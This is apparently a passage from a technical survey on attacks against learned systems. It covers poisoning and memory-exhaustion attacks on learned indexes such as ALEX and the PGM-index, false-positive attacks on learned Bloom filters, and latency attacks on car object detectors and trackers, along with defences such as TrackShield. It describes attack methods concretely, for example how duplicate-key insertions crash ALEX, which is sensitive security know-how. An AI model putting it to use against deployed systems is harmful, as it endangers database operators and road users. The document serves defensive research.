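A learned index fits a curve that gives the share of keys at or below any key. Multiplying that share by the number of keys, $n$, gives the predicted position. If every customer number from 1 to a million is in use, the curve is a straight line and the prediction is exact. Real keys have gaps and clusters, so most designs use many short lines, each covering a small range of keys.

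If a prediction is never more than $e$ positions off, a binary search of the $2e+1$ possible positions takes about $\log_2(2e+1)$ comparisons. The search takes about 7 comparisons if the error is at most 64 positions, and about 13 if the maximum error is 64 times larger, at 4,096 positions.

When the index has no known error limit, it can use exponential search, which looks 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on, positions away from the predicted position until it passes the key, then runs a binary search on the last interval. If the prediction is off by $e$ positions, this takes about $2\log_2 e$ comparisons. Even a prediction that is off by the whole length of a 100-million-record table takes only about 53 comparisons, twice as many as the B-tree.

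The worst case is much worse for insertions. Inserting a record at the front of a tightly packed array of a million records means moving every record already there. Learned indexes that accept insertions need a way to avoid this, and the most damaging attacks exploit the methods they use.

### What each design bounds

| Structure | Prediction error | Lookup time | Insertion time |
|---|---|---|---|
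| B-tree | no prediction | $O(\log n)$ | $O(\log n)$ |
| Recursive model index | no fixed limit | depends on the error | no insertions |
| PGM-index | at most $\varepsilon$ positions | $O(\log^2 n)$ with insertions | $O(\log n)$, averaged over the sequence |
| ALEX | no fixed limit | tree depth plus the logarithm of the node size | may move a whole node's records or trigger repeated splits |

The recursive model index, the original design from 2018, uses one model to choose among thousands of simpler ones, each covering part of the data. It is fast on typical data but has no worst-case guarantees.

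The PGM-index fits lines to the keys so that no predicted position is off by more than a fixed $\varepsilon$. This guarantee is deterministic and holds for every key in any dataset. If the keys are hard to fit, the index needs more lines and perhaps another level.

To accept insertions, the PGM-index keeps separate indexes of sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A new key goes into the smallest empty index, together with the contents of all smaller ones. A lookup may have to search every index, so the bound on lookup time is $\log^2 n$ rather than $\log n$. If the first 20 indexes are full, they hold 1,048,575 keys, and the next insertion merges them all. An attacker cannot cause another merge of that size until about a million more keys have been inserted, so the bound on average insertion time holds for any sequence of insertions, although the request that triggers the merge may still miss its deadline.

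Response times can reveal information even when they are bounded. In *Learned Systems Security*, Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2022) stored 100 keys of their own in a PGM-index alongside other users' keys. With $\varepsilon=128$, looking up their own keys took 271 nanoseconds on average when the other keys followed one distribution and 219 when they followed another. A B-tree took 185 nanoseconds in both cases. Making every response take equally long would hide the difference but remove the speed that justified the learned index.

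### Keys chosen to mislead the model

*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) presented the first poisoning attack on a learned index. The attacker knows the existing keys and adds others before training. Each added key moves every larger key up by one position, so a single insertion can disturb much of the curve relating keys to positions, whereas a false data point in ordinary regression leaves the other points unchanged.

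For the seven keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the best straight line through their positions has a mean squared error of 0.13. Inserting 12 moves the five larger keys up one position and raises the error of the best line to 0.30.

The attack adds keys one at a time, each time choosing the key that increases the error most. Kornaropoulos and colleagues increased the error of a recursive model index by up to 300 times, and the error of one of its second-stage models by up to 3,000 times. They measured error rather than lookup time because the original index's optimised code was not public.

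These factors overstate the delay. A 300-fold increase in squared error makes the typical distance about 17 times larger, which adds about four steps to a binary search. Kornaropoulos and colleagues also warn that a lookup using a poisoned linear model may access ten times as many memory locations, but that figure applies to a search that checks positions one by one.

Later experiments timed the lookups. Bachfischer, Borovica-Gajic and Rubinstein (2022), in *Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures*, poisoned a set of 1,000 synthetic keys. Their summary reports a slowdown of up to 20%, but their detailed results give a factor of up to 1.3 for the PGM-index. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, timed a single linear model. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*,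 tested ALEX on larger samples of real and synthetic keys. In all these tests, the attacker added up to 20% more keys before the index was built.

| Experiment | Structure | Honest keys | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachfischer and colleagues | PGM-index | 1,000 | 1.3 times |
| Bachfischer and colleagues | ALEX | 1,000 | no significant effect |
| Sato and colleagues | one linear model | 1,000 | 1.6 times |
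| Jue | ALEX | up to 100,000 | 1.03 times |

ALEX leaves gaps between records, which probably helps it absorb badly placed keys. In Jue's test, the slowdown didn't grow steadily with the number of poisoned keys, and some poisoned indexes were slightly faster than clean ones.

### A ceiling on the damage

Sato and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the damage that any set of $\lambda$ poisoned keys can do to a line fitted by least squares. Measured attacks can't establish such a bound, because they show only how much damage someone has managed to do.

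They first prove that the worst single key always lies directly next to an existing one, as 12 does in the example. But for several keys, choosing the worst one at each step doesn't always produce the largest error. With two insertions into the same seven keys, that method picks 12 and then 10, for an error of 0.56, while inserting 37 and 38 gives 0.60.

Checking every combination would take far too long, so Sato and colleagues give the attacker two extra advantages:

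1. The attacker may insert copies of existing keys.
2. The index must commit to the slope of its line before the attacker chooses the keys.

Neither change can reduce the damage, so the worst-case damage in the easier problem is an upper bound on the worst-case damage in the real one. For any fixed positive slope, the worst attack puts all the poisoned keys on one existing key or divides them between the two ends. That leaves only about $n+\lambda$ arrangements to compare, so a computer can quickly find the slope that minimizes the damage from the worst one.

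In 3,000 tests with 1,000 honest keys, the upper bound on the error an attack can cause averaged 3% above the error that the step-by-step attack achieved, and was never more than 25% above it. Existing attacks are therefore close to the worst possible for a single line. Adding 4% more keys multiplied the mean squared error by up to ten, and so multiplied the typical distance between predicted and actual positions by up to about three.

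An owner who can tolerate a tenfold increase can use the upper bound to calculate how many insertions are safe before retraining. This guarantee differs from poisoning certificates for classifiers, which prove that a label stays the same.

The ceiling limits the mean squared error (MSE), but an attacker may repeatedly look up the worst-predicted key. That key could be off by as much as $\sqrt{m\cdot\text{MSE}}$ positions, because the squared errors of $m$ keys add up to $m$ times their mean. With 1,200 keys and a ceiling of 100, the error could reach 346 positions, which takes about ten comparisons to search. Searching all 1,200 keys without the model takes eleven. The small size of each model's range therefore limits the time of a single lookup almost as well as the ceiling does. Sato and colleagues' analysis covers only single lines and doesn't bound the error of a whole index made of many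 connected models.

### Insertions that exhaust memory

ALEX adapts while it runs, keeping its nodes between about 60% and 80% full so that there is usually a gap near where a new record belongs. When a node becomes too full or too slow, ALEX splits its key range in half. The parent node holds an array of pointers to its children, and each pointer covers an equal slice of the key range. If a child with only one pointer splits, the parent must double its array to make room for a second pointer.

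An attacker can force this doubling repeatedly by inserting keys into the same narrow range. Twenty doublings turn an array of two pointers into one of two million. At eight bytes each, these pointers fill 16 megabytes, the default limit. Further splits eventually create new nodes below, whose arrays can grow in the same way.

Schuster and colleagues attacked the learned index ALEX by repeatedly picking a random position and inserting 10,000 adjacent keys below it. They needed to know only the approximate range of the existing keys. ALEX used up a 16-gigabyte machine's memory and crashed within 14 seconds, after 14 million insertions. A machine with 512 gigabytes lasted 12 to 15 minutes. The same number of ordinary insertions used just over 10 gigabytes.

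*Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng, 2024) describes an attack that needs far fewer resources and works by inserting the same key hundreds of times. Suppose a node covers keys from 10 to 20 and holds 200 copies of key 13. One more copy makes the node so slow that ALEX splits it, but all 201 copies land in the half from 10 to 15. That half is just as slow, so ALEX splits it again, and all the copies land in the half from 12.5 to 15. No split can separate identical keys, so ALEX keeps splitting until memory runs out.

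Between 423 and 692 insertions crashed ALEX on machines with 64 to 384 gigabytes of memory. Adding memory only delays the crash, because one final insertion sets off the cascade. In comparison tests by Yang and colleagues, the adjacent-key attack exhausted the memory of every machine on only two of four datasets. On another dataset, 200 million insertions used only about 5 gigabytes.

The duplicate-key attack works only if the database allows duplicates. Forbidding duplicates stops this attack but makes the index less useful, and it doesn't stop the adjacent-key attack. Yang and colleagues also considered enlarging a slow node instead of splitting it. This prevents the memory cascade, but each enlargement requires copying the records and refitting the line.

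They modified ALEX in this way and inserted runs of adjacent keys into its largest node. On workloads with equal numbers of reads and writes, attackers who knew the keys or their approximate distribution cut throughput by a factor of 31 to 1,641. Unmodified ALEX slowed by a factor of 2.1 to 12 when it didn't run out of memory first. After the repair, the worst case was in running time rather than memory use. Capping the work that one insertion can trigger would limit both, but the index would then have some slow nodes.

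### Slower lookups in a running index

Jue found a similar contrast between poisoning an index before it is built and attacking it while it runs. Keys chosen before construction to maximise the error of the fitted lines had almost no effect. To test a running index, attackers inserted up to 200,000 keys in batches, and Jue timed lookups of the original keys after each batch. At the peak, lookups took 2 to 2.8 times as long as before the attack, and they often stayed slow. Poorly fitting lines don't explain this slowdown, since the first attack had so little effect. Jue attributes it to the splits and expansions that accumulate as ALEX makes room for new keys.

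One attacker inspected the index and inserted keys next to the longest unbroken run in its largest node. Another picked keys at random from the overall range. The informed attacker sometimes reached a slightly higher peak, but by the end the random one had often done at least as much damage. The random attacker used no feedback and could have chosen every key in advance, which makes it a static adversary, so hiding the index's structure or response times wouldn't have stopped it.

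The damage depended on where the new keys fell in the order of the existing ones. In two datasets, they spread across most of that order and slowed lookups throughout the index. In a dataset of Facebook keys, they fell into a narrow band and did much less harm. Jue points out that legitimate growth or a data migration can disturb an index in similar ways, so a slowdown alone doesn't prove an attack.

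The experiment timed lookups only between batches, so it omits the delay users would experience while the index handled insertions. Jue also compared ALEX with a B-tree only in the test of poisoning before construction.

### Bounds for honest insertions

*Theoretical Analysis of Learned Database Operations under Distribution Shift through Distribution Learnability* (Zeighami and Shahabi, 2024) studies what guarantees are possible for a learned index when nobody is attacking it. The paper assumes that each new key is an independent random draw from a distribution that may change over time. The shift $\delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that any two of these distributions assign to the same set of keys. It is 0 if the distribution never changes and 1 if two of the distributions do not overlap.

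If the distributions are easy enough to model, some learned index has an expected time for lookups and insertions of

$$O\big(\log\log n+\log(\delta n)\big),$$

where the second term disappears if there is no shift. The insertion time is an average over the sequence. The second term arises because a shift of $\delta$ can change predicted positions by roughly $\delta n$, and the index has to search that range.

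For a billion keys, $\log_2 n$ is about 30 and $\log_2\log_2 n$ is about 5. A shift of one in a million raises the 5 to about 15, and a shift of 1% raises it to about 28. Ignoring constant factors, a 1% shift removes most of the advantage over a B-tree, and a shift of $\delta=1$ removes all of it.

A model goes out of date even when the key distribution does not shift, because the number of new keys below a given point varies by chance. Zeighami and Shahabi prove that after $k$ insertions without retraining, a model's expected error is at least $\sqrt k/4$ for some key, however accurate it was at the start. Keeping this error to 64 positions requires retraining at least every $(4\times64)^2=65{,}536$ insertions. Retraining on the whole table that often would take a lot of computation, so practical designs divide the data among many models and update only some of them.

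The time bound applies to the slowest lookup in each dataset, averaged over random datasets, so an attacker who can only read can't invalidate it by choosing difficult queries. Write access lets an attacker break the bound's assumption that keys are drawn independently.

Setting $\delta=1$ doesn't fix this. The distributions that Zeighami and Shahabi treat as realistic have a fixed upper limit on key density, and attackers who insert thousands of adjacent keys, or hundreds of copies of one key, can exceed that limit. The proof also covers only a special version of ALEX with its own rules for tree height and splitting, not the version that ran out of memory. If a writer can insert any keys, the database owner needs a bound that holds for every sequence of writes, which the B-tree and the PGM-index provide.

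The same framework covers cardinality estimation, in which a database estimates how many records match a query without counting them. No search corrects the model here, so its error stays in the answer. For distributions that are easy to store and evaluate, one model can answer in constant time with an expected error of about $\sqrt n$ for $n$ records, or about 1,000 for a million records. That error is 1% of the answer for a query that matches 100,000 records, but it makes the estimate useless for a query that matches 100.

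### Learned Bloom filters

Databases also use models to avoid unnecessary lookups. A Bloom filter is a small table in memory that the database checks to see whether a key might be in storage. The filter never rules out a stored key, but it sometimes returns a false positive for an absent one, which leads to a slow lookup that finds nothing.

A learned Bloom filter puts a model in front. If the model's score for a key exceeds a threshold, the answer is "yes". Otherwise, an ordinary backup filter decides. If the model wrongly accepts a share $f_m$ of absent keys and the backup filter a share $f_b$, the combined false-positive rate is

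$$f_m+(1-f_m)f_b.$$

With both at 0.5%, the rate is just under 1%. Enlarging the backup filter can't bring it below $f_m$.

A false-positive rate estimated on test queries is only a marginal guarantee for queries from the same distribution. An attacker can defeat it by repeating one false positive, which causes a slow lookup each time. The model also makes new false positives easier to find. If a filter wrongly lists a harmless web address as malicious, an attacker can change the address slightly, such as by removing the "s" from "https", and the model may misclassify the variants too.

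*Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) reports that crafted false positives in ordinary Bloom filters can make lookups up to eight times slower in RocksDB, Meta's storage engine, and up to two times slower in Google's LevelDB.

After a false positive, an adaptive filter retrieves the stored key whose fingerprint matched the query and keeps a few more bits of that fingerprint, so that the two no longer match. This limits the false-positive rate for any sequence of queries, including repeated ones. The filter needs a map from fingerprints to the original keys, which it keeps on disk.

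*How to Train Your Filter* (Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey, 2026) compared learned and adaptive filters of equal size. When queries resembled the training data, learned filters had up to 100 times fewer false positives than the alternatives. Under adversarial queries, adaptive filters had up to 1,000 times fewer false positives than other filters. Running the model also made learned filters up to 10,000 times slower to query, and this delay can exceed the time they save by avoiding disk lookups.

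### Secret keys against an adaptive attacker

Cryptography can stop an attacker from learning how to produce new false positives. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes a Bloom filter that scrambles each item with a secret key before storing or checking it. This needs only $\lambda$ extra bits of memory, where $\lambda$ is the length of the key. The attacker can still see which queries get a "yes", but can't use those answers to predict which other items will get one.

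Scrambling only the backup filter doesn't protect a learned filter, because the model can still answer "yes" on its own. Almashaqbeh and colleagues therefore let the model choose between two scrambled backup filters, one of which always gives the final answer. In this design, PRP-LBF, an attacker who has made $t$ queries and then names a new item $x^*$ succeeds with probability

$$\Pr[x^*\text{ is a false positive}]\le\varepsilon+\text{a negligible term},$$

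where $\varepsilon$ is the target false-positive rate. The guarantee holds even if the attacker can inspect the model or has poisoned its training data, because the proof relies only on the backup filters. The extra filter and its key take up memory that could otherwise have lowered the false-positive rate.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
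- The attacker has limited computing power and never obtains the secret keys.
- The stored set doesn't change after construction, and queries don't change the filter.
- Only a new false positive counts as a success.

The last assumption excludes the simplest attack, repeating a query known to give a false positive. An adaptive filter, which changes after queries, would correct that mistake after the first slow lookup, but Almashaqbeh and colleagues leave adaptive learned filters to future work.

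The probability in the guarantee also averages over the ways the filter could have been built. Suppose one in 1,000 filters is broken and answers "yes" to everything. The average barely changes, but an attacker who recognises a broken filter can exploit it every time. In a stricter test, called bet-or-pass, the attacker may decline to guess. The attacker gains $1/\varepsilon$ for a correct guess and loses $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ for a wrong one, so random guessing gains nothing on average. A filter satisfies the test if no feasible strategy earns more than a negligible profit.

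Almashaqbeh and colleagues prove that a second design, Cuckoo-LBF, passes this test. It stores short keyed fingerprints in tables instead of setting bits. With both designs, the owner must build a new filter when adding records, since the proofs cover only a fixed set. Other researchers have proved security for filters that accept insertions, but only for Bloom filters without a model.

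## A car's perception system with a deadline

A car that recognises a pedestrian too late may be unable to stop, so its perception system has a deadline for processing each camera frame. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts this deadline at roughly 33 to 100 milliseconds. As in a learned index, some steps take longer on some inputs than on others, and an attacker who can alter the camera's images can choose inputs that slow those steps down.

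### From one frame to a list of tracked objects

A typical system processes each frame in three steps:

1. A neural network, the detector, proposes boxes that may contain objects and gives each one a confidence score. It performs the same calculations on every image, so its running time hardly varies.
2. The detector usually proposes several boxes for the same pedestrian, so a procedure called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It discards boxes below a confidence threshold and sorts the rest. Then it keeps the most confident box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next remaining box.
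3. The tracker predicts where each object from earlier frames should be now and matches these predictions to the new boxes. An unmatched box can start a new track. An unmatched track stays in memory for a while, often 30 frames, in case the object reappears.

The amount of computation in the second and third steps depends on the content of the image. If ten boxes cover one pedestrian, a single round of comparisons removes nine of them. If $n$ boxes don't overlap, the procedure removes none and makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 5,050 for 101 boxes and about 180 million for 19,000. The tracker compares every track with every box, and finding the best overall matching can take a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of tracks or boxes, whichever is larger.

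### Objects that aren't there

An attacker can slow these steps down by computing a small change to the image that raises the confidence of many boxes above the threshold, including boxes around empty road or sky. Making these boxes small keeps them from overlapping. The attacker can also compute one fixed pattern that works on most frames, and so avoid calculating anything while the car is driving.

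Xia, Gao and Shi (2026), in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, designed such a pattern to keep the real detections intact. They found that the middle 30% of a driving image contains over 71% of the objects, so their attack can leave a middle strip unchanged and fill the areas above and below it with false objects. The table gives their results for three versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, on a desktop graphics processor.

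| Detector and input | Boxes to compare | Duplicate removal | Total time | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, ordinary | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv5s, strongest attack | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18% |
| YOLOv5s, middle strip spared | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64% |
| YOLOv8s, ordinary | 52 | 1.5 ms | 12.8 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv8s, strongest attack | 6,400 | 5.2 ms | 18.2 ms | 21% |
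| YOLOv11s, ordinary | 50 | 1.6 ms | 15.3 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv11s, strongest attack | 7,500 | 6.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 9% |

On YOLOv5s, the strongest attack produced 188 times as many boxes, but removing duplicates took only 18 times as long, probably because a graphics processor makes many comparisons at once. The total time rose by a factor of only 2.7 because the detector itself took no longer.

Whether a slower step causes a missed deadline depends on its share of the total time. The survey of latency attacks by Gu and colleagues gives a simple rule. If a step normally takes a share $f$ of the frame time $T$ and becomes $A$ times slower, the frame misses its deadline $D$ when

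$$A>1+\frac{D/T-1}{f}.$$

Xia and colleagues use a deadline of 30 milliseconds. On YOLOv5s, duplicate removal would have to become about ten times slower to miss the deadline. The strongest attack slows it that much but hides most of the real objects, and the stealthier one doesn't slow it enough. No attack they tried on the two newer versions pushed the total time above 21 milliseconds.

### EVADE and the practical limits of attacks

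Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, concluded that attacks on duplicate removal are "just fantasy" in their current form. They used their evaluation framework, EVADE, to test four published attacks on 15 YOLO models. The attacks failed when the target was a different version or size of YOLO from the one the attacker had used. Attacks that used a fixed pattern also failed on a new dataset, even when both datasets consisted of driving scenes. The attacks still worked after the model was converted to other file formats.

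EVADE also measured how long duplicate removal takes for different numbers of boxes on seven hardware platforms. YOLOv5 passes on at most 25,000 boxes and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. On a graphics processor, duplicate removal met deadlines of 100 to 500 milliseconds even at these maximums. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv5's maximum could cause a delay of two seconds, while the delay for YOLOv8's maximum stayed under half a second.

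These findings are compatible with the table because Xia and colleagues used a much shorter deadline and attacked the same model they designed the pattern for. Other evidence on transfer is mixed. *Overload* (2023), which describes one of the four attacks, had already reported no transfer between models of the YOLOv5 family. *SlowPerception* (2024) found that a pattern designed against several YOLO versions at once could make them about 200 times slower, so an attacker may not need to know which of those versions a car uses.

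EVADE did not test an attack by Muller, Song and colleagues because the attack's code was not public. They projected light onto a scene and reported delays of up to 8.1 seconds. EVADE also concentrated on duplicate removal, whereas the largest delays in later experiments came from the tracker.

### Predicting the slowest frame from measured times

A failed attack doesn't prove that every frame will meet its deadline. Engineers have two routes to such a guarantee. One is to prove a limit on the number of operations and then analyse the hardware to find the longest time each operation could take. If step $i$ performs at most $N_i$ operations and each takes at most $c_i$, then

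$$T\le\sum_i N_i\,c_i.$$

The hardware analysis must allow for slow memory access and for other programs using the same processor, because both can change the running time even when the number of operations stays the same.

The other approach, probabilistic worst-case execution time, treats the running time as random and estimates how often it will exceed a given limit. Engineers usually need probabilities too small to measure directly, so they use extreme-value theory to extrapolate from the slowest runs they have recorded.

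Let $T_1,\dots,T_n$ be independent running times from the same distribution, and let $M_n$ be the largest. Suppose there are constants $a_n>0$ and $b_n$ for which the distribution of $(M_n-b_n)/a_n$ approaches a limit that isn't concentrated on a single value. The limit must then have the form

$$\Pr\!\left[\frac{M_n-b_n}{a_n}\le z\right]\to\exp\!\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

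Here $\mu$ gives the location of the distribution, $\sigma$ its spread, and $\xi$ the shape of its tail. The same result describes how far the slow runs exceed a high threshold $u$:

$$\Pr[T>u+t\mid T>u]\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi t}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $s$ is another scale parameter. If $\xi$ is negative, the running time has a finite maximum. At $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $e^{-t/s}$, so very slow runs quickly become rare. If $\xi$ is positive, they become rare much more slowly.

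Suppose 1% of frames take more than 45 milliseconds and $s$ is 1 millisecond. With $\xi=0$, about one frame in 15,000 takes more than 50 milliseconds, and one in a billion takes more than 61 milliseconds. With $\xi=0.2$, one frame in 3,200 takes more than 50 milliseconds, and one in a billion takes more than 166 milliseconds. A small error in the shape $\xi$ therefore changes the prediction a lot, and an engineer has to estimate $\xi$ from a few slow runs.

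### How well the predictions held for learning software

Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, tested this method on programs that train or use machine-learning models. In ten experiments with linear classifiers, they fitted the curve to at most 261 training runs and predicted how long the longest of the next 1,000 to 10,000 runs would take. In 25 of 30 comparisons, the predictions were more accurate than simply using the longest run so far as the maximum. But 22 of the 30 predictions were too low, and a deadline based on a low prediction can be missed.

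For four other training algorithms, the observed maximum fell within the predicted 95% range in 57% of cases. The method did worst on logistic regression, where it predicted a maximum of 11.4 seconds over the next 1,000 runs, with a range of 10.9 to 11.8. The actual maximum was 26.8 seconds.

Part of this shortfall occurs because the method estimates the time that one run in 1,000 exceeds on average. Even if the fitted curve is perfect, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 independent runs will exceed that time, so the estimate is a poor upper limit for those runs.

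Three further tests used neural networks as controllers, for example to balance a ball on a beam. They measured how long the simulated ball or pendulum took to settle, and the observed maximum was in range in nine of 12 cases. Because the tests did not measure how long the network took to compute an answer, they give little evidence about a detector's response time.

Video also violates the independence assumption, because consecutive frames are similar and tracks carried over from one frame add work to the next. An engineer can reduce this problem by measuring frames taken far apart.

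The estimates also hold only for the population sampled, as Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan warn, and an attacker's frames come from outside it. In the TrackShield experiments, no ordinary frame took longer than 50 milliseconds, but every attacked frame did when there was no defence. If the sample included some attacked frames, the estimates would cover that attack only when attacked frames occurred in the same proportion, and they still wouldn't cover a stronger attack.

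### Limits before and after a costly step

A proved limit on the number of operations avoids this problem because it holds for any image. The simplest way to get one is an admission cap, which limits how many items enter a step that takes many operations. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that people easily confuse this with an output cap, which limits only how many items leave the step. The table compares the two caps for 19,000 boxes that don't overlap.

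| Rule for duplicate removal | Comparisons | Boxes passed on |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 180 million | 19,000 |
| Admit only the 1,000 most confident boxes | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| Stop after keeping 300 boxes | 5.7 million | 300 |
| Finish, then pass on only 300 boxes | 180 million | 300 |

Sorting the boxes before applying the admission cap adds about 270,000 steps. The rule in the last row saves no comparisons, although the next step receives as few boxes as in the row above. The distinction matters less for a language model, because each additional piece of output takes another step.

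The standard YOLO software caps the number of boxes at 30,000 before duplicate removal and 300 after it. The first cap never takes effect because neither YOLOv5 nor YOLOv8 can produce that many boxes. In the EVADE tests, lowering the second cap to 10 reduced the number of boxes passed on during an attack from 152–300 to 6–8. The lower cap protects the tracker from a sudden surge of boxes, but these results don't show that duplicate removal became faster.

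The other two defences in EVADE process the image before detection. One uses an image-generating model to remove unusual patterns, and the other uses JPEG compression. Both brought the number of boxes close to normal in most tests, but neither was tested against a pattern designed to survive the processing.

### False objects that stay in memory

Limiting how many boxes the detector outputs per frame doesn't stop false objects from accumulating in the tracker. Suppose the limit is 500 boxes and the tracker keeps an unmatched track for 30 frames. An attacker who starts new tracks in every frame could fill the tracker's memory with about 15,000 of them. Matching these against 500 new boxes takes about 7.5 million comparisons. SlowTrack, an attack published in 2024, works this way.

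Replacing the detector with one that needs no duplicate removal doesn't solve the problem either. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, but the tracker slowed down. A fixed pattern that changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 made detection plus tracking with ByteTrack, a common tracker, take 1.09 to 1.47 times as long, though it still met every 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32, which are easier to notice, one combination of detector and tracker became 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline.

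### TrackShield

TrackShield adds three controls to ByteTrack, which matches tracks and boxes in three rounds:

- Fixed admission caps limit the number of tracks and boxes in each round. They are always active.
- A monitor calculates an anomaly score from counts such as the number of tracks and unmatched boxes. When the score exceeds a threshold, TrackShield allows at most 15 new tracks in that frame.
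- If three of the last five frames exceed the threshold, TrackShield deletes tracks that look false because they are young, rarely matched or low in confidence. With the default settings, this deletes every new track.

The guarantee comes from the caps alone. In the timing experiments, they admitted at most 24 tracks and 20 boxes to the first round, 4 and 19 to the second, and 2 and 4 to the third. The number of pairs to compare is therefore at most

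$$24\times20+4\times19+2\times4=564$$

for every possible frame. This bound has no confidence parameter, and it holds even if the attacker completely fools the monitor.

Gu and colleagues ran SlowTrack's published code against the system on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. They set the deadline at 50 milliseconds because the system already took more than 33 milliseconds on ordinary video.

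| Input and defence | Average number of tracks | Average tracking time | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Ordinary video, full TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor and its responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

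The caps account for most of the reduction in tracking time, but with the caps alone, four in five frames still missed the deadline. Cutting missed deadlines to 0.7% also required deleting suspicious tracks, a step that depends on the monitor, and no proof supports it. The 0.7% is about ten of 1,500 measurements, made by replaying the same 300 frames five times, so it covers one attack on one video. On six video sequences where the attack worked, full TrackShield made tracking 23 to 27 times faster than without a defence.

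Gu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to TrackShield. They computed the altered frames against the undefended system and then replayed them. An adaptive attacker can't force more than 564 comparisons, but might add false objects slowly enough to keep the anomaly score low. If that worked, the result could resemble the caps-only row. It could also get worse over time, because the caps leave excluded tracks in memory and many of them never expire. In the caps-only test, the number of tracks was still growing when the measurements ended.

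An attacker could also target steps that have no cap. Gu and colleagues added their caps to another tracker, which uses a neural network to compare the appearance of objects, but the attack still made tracking take 10.94 seconds per frame. The network took about 10.85 of those seconds because it processed all the boxes before the caps took effect.

For the same reason, the count of 564 comparisons doesn't prove a running time in milliseconds. A full guarantee would also need the hardware analysis and limits on every other step. An easier compromise would be to fill every cap with artificial boxes and tracks and measure the running time repeatedly. Extreme-value theory could then describe the remaining variation, which would come mostly from the hardware. This approach would be sound only if the attacker couldn't make two equally full frames take very different times.

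### On time but nearly blind

Gu and colleagues measured accuracy with a standard score that starts at 100% and subtracts missed objects, false objects and confused identities, each as a percentage of the true number of objects. Many false objects can push the score far below zero. The test video contained 12,075 object positions in 400 frames.

| Anomaly threshold | Score, ordinary video | Missed, ordinary video | Score, attack | Missed, attack |
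|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.57% | 3,860 | −1,544.08% | 8,263 |
| 4 | 17.43% | 9,938 | −0.07% | 12,047 |
| 6 (default) | 56.51% | 4,007 | −0.07% | 12,047 |
| 8 or 10 | 56.75% | 3,975 | −0.13% | 12,047 |

On ordinary video, the default setting lowers the score by about one point. At a threshold of 4, the monitor reacts to nearly every ordinary frame and TrackShield keeps deleting new tracks, so the score collapses. In a separate test, exempting each new track from deletion in its first frame and relaxing one of the deletion rules brought the score back to 56.99%.

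Under attack, TrackShield removes nearly all of the 189,508 false objects, but it finds only 28 of the 12,075 real ones. The undefended tracker found 3,812 of the real objects, though far too late. Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt but poor answer still gives other parts of the car a chance to react, for instance by switching to a fallback. That is a reasonable aim, but the fallback must work without a usable list of nearby objects, and an attacker who only wants to trigger it can still do so.

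The accuracy tests also used looser caps than the timing tests (up to 1,986 comparisons instead of 564) and a lower confidence threshold for boxes. The one-point loss in accuracy and the 0.7% miss rate therefore come from different configurations, and nobody has shown that one configuration achieves both.

### A crowded street

A cap can't distinguish many false objects from many real people. Suppose 35 pedestrians are in view, each with one confident box, and the first round admits 20 boxes. TrackShield discards the 15 least confident boxes for that frame, and these may belong to people far away or half hidden behind a car. It also prioritises the tracks that have lasted longest, so a person who has just stepped into the road has low priority.

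Gu and colleagues set each of the six caps at the 99th percentile of the counts in ordinary video, so each should take effect in about 1% of such frames. In the accuracy test at the default threshold, at least one cap took effect in 11.2% of ordinary frames. The combined share can exceed 1% because there are six caps and because discarding a box or track in one frame also affects the next. Gu and colleagues calibrated the caps on the same video they used for testing, so the caps would take effect more often on a street busier than that video.

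The monitor learns what is normal from recent frames, but it excludes any frame in which a cap took effect. On a long stretch of road where the crowd exceeds a cap in every frame, the monitor never learns that crowds are normal there, and it may keep deleting the tracks of real people.

The most crowded of the seven test sequences averaged 41.5 tracks. The attack had little effect there, raising the average to 50.2. TrackShield then cut it to 4.0, so in this case the defence probably did more harm than the attack.

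The TrackFlood experiments used a simpler cap between the detector and the tracker and showed a similar problem. For one detector, which found 22.8 objects per frame in ordinary driving scenes, the attack made the system 8% slower. A cap of ten boxes reduced the slowdown to 1% but let through only 42% of the boxes in ordinary scenes. A cap of 40 let through 97% of them but reduced the slowdown only to 7%.

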